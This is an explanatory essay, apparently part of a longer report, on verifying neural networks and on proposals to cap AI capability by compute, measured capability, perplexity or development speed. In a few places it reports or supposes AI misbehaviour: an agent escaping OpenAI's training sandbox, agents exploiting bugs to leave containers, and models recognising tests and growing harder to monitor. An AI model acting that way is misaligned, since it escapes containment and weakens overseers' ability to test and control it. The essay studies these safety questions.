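In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 neural networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scored five possible turn advisories. The team tried to prove ten rules, including that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

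Those networks are now easy to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which tools run on hardware of equal cost. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each within a time limit of under two minutes. They proved that the rule held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

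The contest is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, against eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks a year later. The overall winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track. Its results on some of the benchmarks show what is still hard:

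| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (small images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (small images) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary networks (traffic signs) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

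Size alone clearly doesn't decide the matter. VGGNet16, the largest network in the contest, has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, and the tool proved every property asked of it. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a ReLU network, and each kind needs its own limits. The ones in the contest were deliberately small, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. (The organisers of that benchmark had removed the easiest questions, so the success rate would be higher on a random sample.)

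The VGGNet16 proofs are also narrower than one might expect from the network's parameter count. Each shows that the label of one photograph stays the same under small changes to some or all of its pixels, and some cover changes to only a single pixel. The proofs do not extend to other photographs. The ACAS Xu rules cover whole ranges of flight conditions, which is much closer to what people usually mean by proving a system safe.

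The verifiers can be wrong too. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but that benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that would expose a false claim, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed and that contained hidden counterexamples. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which real networks don't use. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal that tools should output proofs for others to check. Until they do, users have to trust that a complicated program worked correctly when it reported a proof.

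### Parts of a language model

Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them. The paper therefore argues for claims about sets of inputs that have a compact description, such as all the strings that a simple grammar allows.

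The contest's safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem by leaving the language model unverified. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools check only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes the list as input. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the benchmark defines a box around the numbers for its paraphrases, and the tools check whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside. Two tools settled all 1,080 boxes, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that falls outside the box.

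Some researchers have begun to verify GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified limits on the attention in GPT-2's first two layers. Attention is the step in which a transformer computes how much weight each token gives to the others.

Researchers often interpret a language model by fitting a simpler stand-in to one of its layers. The stand-in's features carry labels such as "pathogen", which researchers read as a description of what the model is computing. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and certified how far the stand-in could then differ from the layer. The certified gap grew in later layers, to the point where they doubt that the labels still mean much. Training the stand-in with verification in mind cut the gap by about 90% at one layer.

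Even then, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 most active features when words were replaced with synonyms. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. The verifiers also can't yet track a set of inputs through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region at each layer from the inputs they had tried, so their guarantees cover individual layers but not the full computation from prompt to answer.

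### Proofs that use what the network learned

A verifier could do better if someone first worked out how the network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by recovering human-readable algorithms from a network's weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 151 tiny transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

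The networks turned out to use a simple method. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 60 gets roughly 40 times as much as 57. It then copies whatever it attended to. Gross and colleagues used this to write proofs of different lengths, measured by the arithmetic operations needed to check them:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
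| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check each part of the network separately | 2^25, or about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the learned method | 2^21, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its result is less than five percentage points weaker. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst case for their order. The third proof takes 16 times less work than the second but weakens the result much more.

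The loss comes from the parts of the network that nobody can explain. They look like noise and do little harm in practice. But a proof has to assume that they combine in the most damaging way, and the assumed damage grows from one part to the next. One variant with a crude limit on this noise guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million for a network that is right more than 99% of the time. The problem would presumably be far worse in a model with a hundred layers.

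These are also guarantees about average accuracy. A proof of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify which ones. A worst-case guarantee would require a proof of 100% accuracy.

Follow-up work has extended compact proofs to more tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that two groups obtained useful bounds for models that solve more interesting problems. It also tries to build proofs from crosscoders, which extract features that several layers share. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. This may be their most practical use for now. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs still worked only on small models as of August 2026, as did a related attempt to find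 provably correct circuits inside networks.

### The plan to guarantee safety anyway

Some researchers reject the three-way choice and want to extend verification until it covers powerful AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reasoned that even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. In their proposal, a network would learn to do a task, other AI systems would extract what it had learned into ordinary code, and people would run only code that came with a proof. No one would have to prove theorems about a huge network directly, and people would have to trust only the small program that checks the proof.

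David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the programme a general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

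The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. In the valve example, the world model would cover the gas, the pipe and the ways a sensor can fail, and the specification would concern the true pressure. The verifier would then have to consider a stuck sensor, which the code proof in the first section missed.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme whose first director was Dalrymple. Under the original plan, advanced AI would help experts build world models and proofs for particular industries, such as electricity grids. A "gatekeeper" would then let an AI system act only within the proven limits.

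One benchmark in the 2026 contest is a small example of this idea. Tools must determine whether a measure of a simulated quadrotor drone's distance from stable flight always shrinks when a 275-parameter network steers it. Two tools settled all 80 questions, proving that the measure shrinks in 68 of them. But the world model is also a small neural network, trained to approximate how the drone moves, so whether the proofs apply to a real drone depends on how accurate that approximation is.

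### Letting AI write the proofs

The programme needs proofs to take much less work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent on tools.

Language models suit this kind of work because a proof checker rejects any proof with an invented step, whereas such a step in an essay can mislead a reader. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it complied. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Newer models probably do better.

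AI can also help build the verifiers. Two researchers had Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 contest and gave no wrong answers in the regular track, which is a good test record but not a proof that it is correct. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explores a stricter approach, in which language models write the rules for computing limits and a separate check establishes that the rules are sound. The models often produced code too faulty to check.

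So far these gains mostly concern ordinary software, which helps safety because software surrounds every AI system. Proofs that are easy to produce could remove many of the bugs that an AI agent might exploit to escape its container. But they don't make a large network's weights verifiable, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification is wrong.

### Proofs about models of the world

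Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argues that the main obstacle is describing the physical world, not the mathematics. A proof applies to a symbolic model, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to build one. Even with complete rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to predict the effects of an AI system's actions. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have known about for decades.

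Verification is hardest in biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. He also thinks developers who built only verified software instead of general AI couldn't compete.

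Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, which would make verification more necessary, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, which would make past difficulties a poor guide. He also notes that sceptics have attacked formal methods since the early days of computing, most famously in a 1979 paper by three leading computer scientists. The proof of seL4 suggests that some of that scepticism went too far. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce, but it wouldn't supply the missing facts about cells or people, so Omohundro's reply doesn't answer Dickson's main objection.

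A stronger reply is that a world model can be useful without being accurate, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. An engineer who doesn't know how a pressure sensor drifts can assume that it may be off by up to 2 bar, and require the valve to shut at any reading above 6 bar. The true pressure then can't pass 8 bar with the valve open. If the sensor sticks at 5 bar while the pressure climbs to 9, the assumption is false and the guarantee fails. A second sensor could expose the error and trigger a shutdown. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA included a fallback of this kind.

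Verification works where people can name a safety margin that is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to leave the system useful. They can often name one for pipes, aircraft and power lines. Nobody can for the effects of a conversation on a user's beliefs, because any margin wide enough to be safe would rule out nearly every sentence. Even chip designers, who work with thoroughly understood components, formally verify parts such as the division circuit but rely on randomised simulation for the whole design.

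### What is provable today

| Property | Provable? | What limits the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code meets a written specification | Yes, up to the core of an operating system | Labour, which AI is reducing, and errors in the specification |
| A small network obeys a rule over a whole range of conditions | Usually, with a few inputs and thousands of parameters | The number of cases |
| An image classifier keeps its label when one given image changes slightly | Often, in one case with 138 million parameters | Says nothing about other images; harder for transformers |
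| A machine controlled by a small network stays within physical limits | Sometimes | The accuracy of the world model |
| A tiny transformer reaches some average accuracy over all inputs | Yes | Unexplained noise; individual errors remain possible |
| Single layers of GPT-2 behave within limits near given inputs | Partly | Verifiers don't yet scale to the full model |
| A large language model never produces a forbidden output, whatever the prompt | No | The number of inputs and the size and type of network |
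| An AI system does not manipulate people or help to create a pathogen | No | No adequate specification or world model |

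## Limiting how capable systems become

If nobody can prove that a large language model is safe, developers could stop building more capable ones until somebody can. Most supporters of this idea would limit how capable any type of system becomes, but Yao's version, "Shape Capability", would restrict which types people build.

Some want such a *capability ceiling* to be permanent. US members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Others would lift the ceiling once developers meet some condition. Designing a conditional ceiling requires deciding which quantity to limit, at what level, what developers must show before they go further, and who checks that they comply.

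There are four main candidates for the quantity:

| Quantity | When a developer knows it | How capability can rise anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms, longer reasoning |
| Measured capability | Mostly after training | Tests that miss what a model can do |
| Perplexity | During training, and roughly beforehand | Longer reasoning, tools, further training |
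| Speed of development | At any time | Bigger steps from one model to the next |

### Training compute

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total depends on how many chips run and for how long, so a developer knows it in advance. An inspector who has counted the chips can calculate the maximum the developer could have used.

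In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty to limit training compute. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could train models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring, and further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using current AI applications. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the draft would ban new models with even a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

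The draft also requires anyone with more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres), or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in a monitored facility. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 chips need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Someone who stays below the chip limit can therefore train a small model but is very unlikely to be able to train one large enough to be banned.

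*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns that as training methods improve, a given level of capability gradually takes less compute, which weakens the link between any fixed threshold and risk. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be reached within MIRI's limit in about four and a half years. The MIRI team proposes allowing for lower thresholds later and banning research that would reduce the compute needed for dangerous training. The ban makes the treaty much more intrusive, since governments would have to police what researchers study as well as what data centres run.

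Most compute thresholds in policy identify developers who must test their models or report on them, rather than limiting how much compute developers may use. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the filter, arguing that the most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Anthropic (2026) proposed such rules in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic expects to replace the compute figure with capability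 thresholds eventually.

An imprecise threshold does less harm when it determines which models need testing than when it sets a limit no model may exceed. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to pay for some unnecessary tests in the first case, but nobody gets the model in the second.

### Measured capability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines a law for developers of the most advanced models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, with regulators blocking the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold unless safety has improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them.

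Limiting capabilities addresses people's worries more directly than limiting training compute. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train. But developers can test for that ability only once they have a model, so a rule against *training* such a model depends on a forecast of what it will be able to do.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. If it can try 50 times and can tell when it has succeeded, it has a 99.5% chance of solving the task (1 − 0.9^50). The same model could fall below a threshold in one laboratory's test and above it in another's. A test that allows one attempt would badly understate what an attacker with a modest budget could do.

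### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. He made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers begin by training a model on a huge body of text to predict each next token, a stage called pretraining. *Perplexity* measures how good the predictions are on text that the developers held back. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

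perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* describes perplexity as the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. Suppose a model reads "The valve stays shut" as four tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The inverses multiply to 4 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

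Researchers often use the logarithm instead, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39. Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexities for the first time. The middle column below converts them, on the assumption that he used natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
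| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model, "groundbreaking results" on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", of a kind he can't predict |

Between the first row and the third, the model's typical probability for the correct next token (again a geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki argues that large and unforeseen abilities appeared during this seemingly small rise.

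He expects AI systems to start making discoveries in pretraining itself, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research could keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

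Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI published it the same day as Amodei's essay. One principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity "used alongside other evaluations". They say the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people or tools can tell from a system's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

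Their other principle is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly. They write that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

A practical advantage of limiting perplexity is that developers can predict when a model will reach the limit, whereas nobody can predict hacking ability nearly as accurately. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the finished model's loss, which is log-perplexity, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

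### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity measures the model that comes out of pretraining, but much of the recent progress came after that stage. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness, because written-out reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. For example, a model asked for 347 × 286 without written reasoning has to produce the answer at once. If the same pretrained model, with the same perplexity, first writes down 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, it only has to add three numbers to get 99,242.

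In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's own figures, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A perplexity limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

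This gap may be less serious than it looks, at least if the limit is meant to keep models monitorable. Developers who could not improve pretraining would have more reason to improve models' reasoning, which leaves a written record that a monitor can read. But this helps only as long as the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's behaviour.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. In the valve example, another company's model might split the same sentence into eight shorter tokens. If it gave the whole sentence the same probability, 1/256, its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2. It would seem twice as good at prediction even though it predicted the sentence equally well.

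Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested bits per byte as a remedy. A probability of 1/256 corresponds to eight bits, and "The valve stays shut" is 20 bytes long, so both models score 0.4 bits per byte. Microsoft could already compare one of its models with OpenAI's, because the two split text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test set. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

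Measuring capability in bits per byte requires choosing which text to test on. OpenAI's published scores are for its own internal code, which most rivals can't see. A public test set would be fairer, but developers might end up training on it, which would lower (improve) their scores without making their models more capable in general.

A ceiling also gives developers a reason to make their models score badly. A company close to the limit could flatten its model's probabilities, making every prediction less confident. This would raise the perplexity without changing how the model ranked the possible next tokens, and the company could reverse the change after the test. An inspector would need direct access to the model to rule this out.

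An equal drop in log-perplexity also closes more of the remaining gap as models approach the lowest achievable value. That floor is above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable, but nobody knows where it is. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have closed about a fifth of the gap, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it. Pachocki therefore expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger increases in intelligence as models near the floor.

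An average score also does not show whether a particular answer is accurate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. A medical text can be highly predictable except for one digit in a dose.

Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several, which is how OpenAI proposes to use it. The larger problem is that nobody has said where the limit should be. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki names no first limit or starting date. He doesn't propose a limit of 0.70, though his remarks about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 might suggest one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the later post by Altman and Brockman also leaves open who would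 check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The condition for going further is vague too. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would confirm it.

### Speed

A limit on speed avoids the question of where to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. In the November sequel, he added a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and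 safety research would be exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei calls an experiment and which could become longer.

A waiting period slows development proportionally more when development is fast, so the rule matters most in the scenario it is meant for. If a company needs six months to build a new model with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait makes each cycle about 50% longer and a 14-day wait about 8% longer. If AI cut those six months to one, the 90-day wait would make the cycle four times as long and the 14-day wait would make it 47% longer. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26.

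The rule does not limit how much better each generation is. It might even encourage larger jumps, or a long series of small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable".

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the companies should stop, and he considers a wait of 14 days per generation absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that once self-improvement takes off, the decisive level is six generations away. Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by 84 days. The waits that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 12 to 18 months. That is long enough for some useful safety research, but it is not a reason to expect the research to succeed.

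*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that the US government first mandate a temporary pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The group would start with a pause because it is relatively simple to enforce. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models for users. Later, progress would resume at a slower pace under rules that could work better but are harder to carry out.

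### What companies have actually held back

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. Altman and Brockman say the company used the time for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", but they don't say how large it was.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and admits it is small. Anthropic has meanwhile moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

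Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original date in November, so nobody can confirm that anything moved. In Anthropic's favour, it mentions that the company told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models in September and November.

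The two cases show that leading companies will sometimes give up several weeks of progress even when no agreement binds their rivals. They are weak evidence that a company would obey a real ceiling, because neither company had to pass a test set by someone else and each decided for itself when it had done enough.

### Would less capable systems be easier to verify?

A capability ceiling that lasts until someone can prove a system safe makes sense only if there is some prospect of a proof. Keeping systems below the ceiling doesn't ensure that they can be proved safe, because that depends at least as much on the type of network and the property being checked as on capability. In the 2026 verification contest, the leading tool had more trouble with tiny vision transformers than with a far larger image classifier.

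By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, too little for MIRI's draft treaty to require monitoring. GPT-2 can do little more than write passable paragraphs, yet verifiers still can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model. A limit that allowed only language models people can verify would have to be far below 10^22 FLOP, and models trained under it would hardly be useful.

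Limiting a system's capability can still reduce risk even if its safety cannot be verified. A weaker system can do less damage when it fails, and it may be easier to monitor. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as perplexity falls further, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. If he is right, a limit on capability would keep tests and monitors useful, which is a more modest but more realistic aim than verification.

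A ceiling also gives researchers time, but how useful that is depends on whether they know what to do with it. A few years might help a great deal if the obstacle is that proofs take too much labour, but might change very little if nobody can write down what "do not manipulate people" means. In the second case, a ceiling that waits for verification would in practice be permanent. This may be why OpenAI and Amodei make their limits depend on better monitoring and safeguards instead of proof.

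### Checking compliance

Compute is the easiest of the four quantities for outsiders to check. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and look for the same chips in declared data centres. MIRI's draft combines this tracking with monitoring of how developers use the chips, because it assumes that the parties won't trust one another.

The count of chips would have to be nearly complete. A thousand H100s, running at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. They need a little over a megawatt of power including cooling, too little for them to stand out in satellite images. The world has millions of such chips, so a treaty could fail if inspectors lost track of a small fraction of 1% of them. A secret attempt to match the largest training runs, at 10^26 FLOP or more, would be much easier to find, because it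 would take those thousand chips about eight years or require a far larger site.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. Large-scale pretraining requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can run a model for users on its own. Limiting the connections between groups of chips would therefore hinder pretraining more than ordinary use. The difference is smaller for reinforcement learning, a common training method after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Most of its computation can consist of running the model, which looks much like serving users.

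Checking perplexity, capability or a waiting period requires someone inside the company. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors have, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Results so far are mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the speed of Anthropic's capability progress had almost doubled over the past year, mostly because of the company's use of its own AI. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

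Even an evaluator with full access would struggle to judge which projects qualify for the waiting period's safety research exemption, because a better method for detecting errors in a model's reasoning can help people monitor that model and help developers train a stronger one. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company itself decides which purpose a project serves.

Limits on chips are easier to check from outside a company than limits on capability, but chips are a poor guide to what a model can do, which is what matters. A combined rule would probably be better than any single one. It would use compute to decide which developers to inspect, and tests inside those companies to decide whether they may continue.

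### Rivals and motives

The most common objection to any limit is that someone else will ignore it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei made his first proposal in September, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

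The objection is weak for short delays. Amodei estimates that American models are at times 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. American companies are usually only a few months apart, so a company that delayed alone would lose a larger share of its lead than the country would. This is a reason for a law that covers all of them, and Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, to protect the lead while American companies slow down.

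A national law would not be enough to maintain a ceiling for years, because a country that is 12 months ahead could pause for only 12 months before losing its lead. Amodei opposes stopping altogether because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. A treaty that bound every relevant country would remove the concern about authoritarian states, provided that compliance checks worked. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause. His answer would show how much of the case against a ceiling depends on concern about China. Even with a treaty, a ceiling would still mean losing benefits, which are the main argument for deploying systems without proof of safety.

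Another objection is that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", or frightening governments into rules that would protect it from competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed what they said. Others have accused the company of wanting too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says its lobbying has aimed at minimal oversight, despite what Amodei, its chief executive, writes in essays. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI, although Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further than a federal law.

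Sincerity is hard to judge, but a rule's effect on competition is easier to predict. Audits and risk reports cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one, which is why Amodei's proposals exempt smaller developers. A ceiling on capability instead stops the leading companies from advancing while the others catch up, until all of them sell models of about the same strength. A market leader that wanted rules only to protect its position would therefore have much more reason to ask for audits and risk reports than for a ceiling.

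## Limiting what form systems take

Unlike a capability ceiling, which stops every design at the same level, a restriction on form lets developers make a system as capable as they can, as long as people can inspect the design or prove things about it. The ten-sensor valve controller with a blocking line loses nothing by meeting such a restriction, because the valve should stay shut at the blocked readings anyway. Making a neural network meet one usually means accepting lower accuracy, using more computing power, or giving up the convenience of one system that does everything.

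### Training a network to be provable

A verifier is normally run on a finished network. In *certified training*, the developer also runs a simple verifier during training and adjusts the weights to tighten the limits the verifier computes.

For the earlier valve network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), intervals gave a limit of 4, twice the true maximum. For the network y = 2·ReLU(x₁), intervals alone give the exact limit of 2. Training that penalises a high interval limit pushes the weights towards networks like this one. But the new network ignores the second sensor, so when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it outputs 0 where the old network outputs 1. If 1 was the right answer, the training has made the limit easier to prove but the network less accurate.

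Researchers mostly measure this loss of accuracy on small photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. In 2024, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported networks that labelled about 80% of its test images correctly. For about 64% of the test images, a verifier could prove that the label was right and would stay right even if every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. For changes of up to 8, the two figures were about 54% and 35%. Larger networks with ordinary training label over 95% of the images correctly but have almost no such guarantees.

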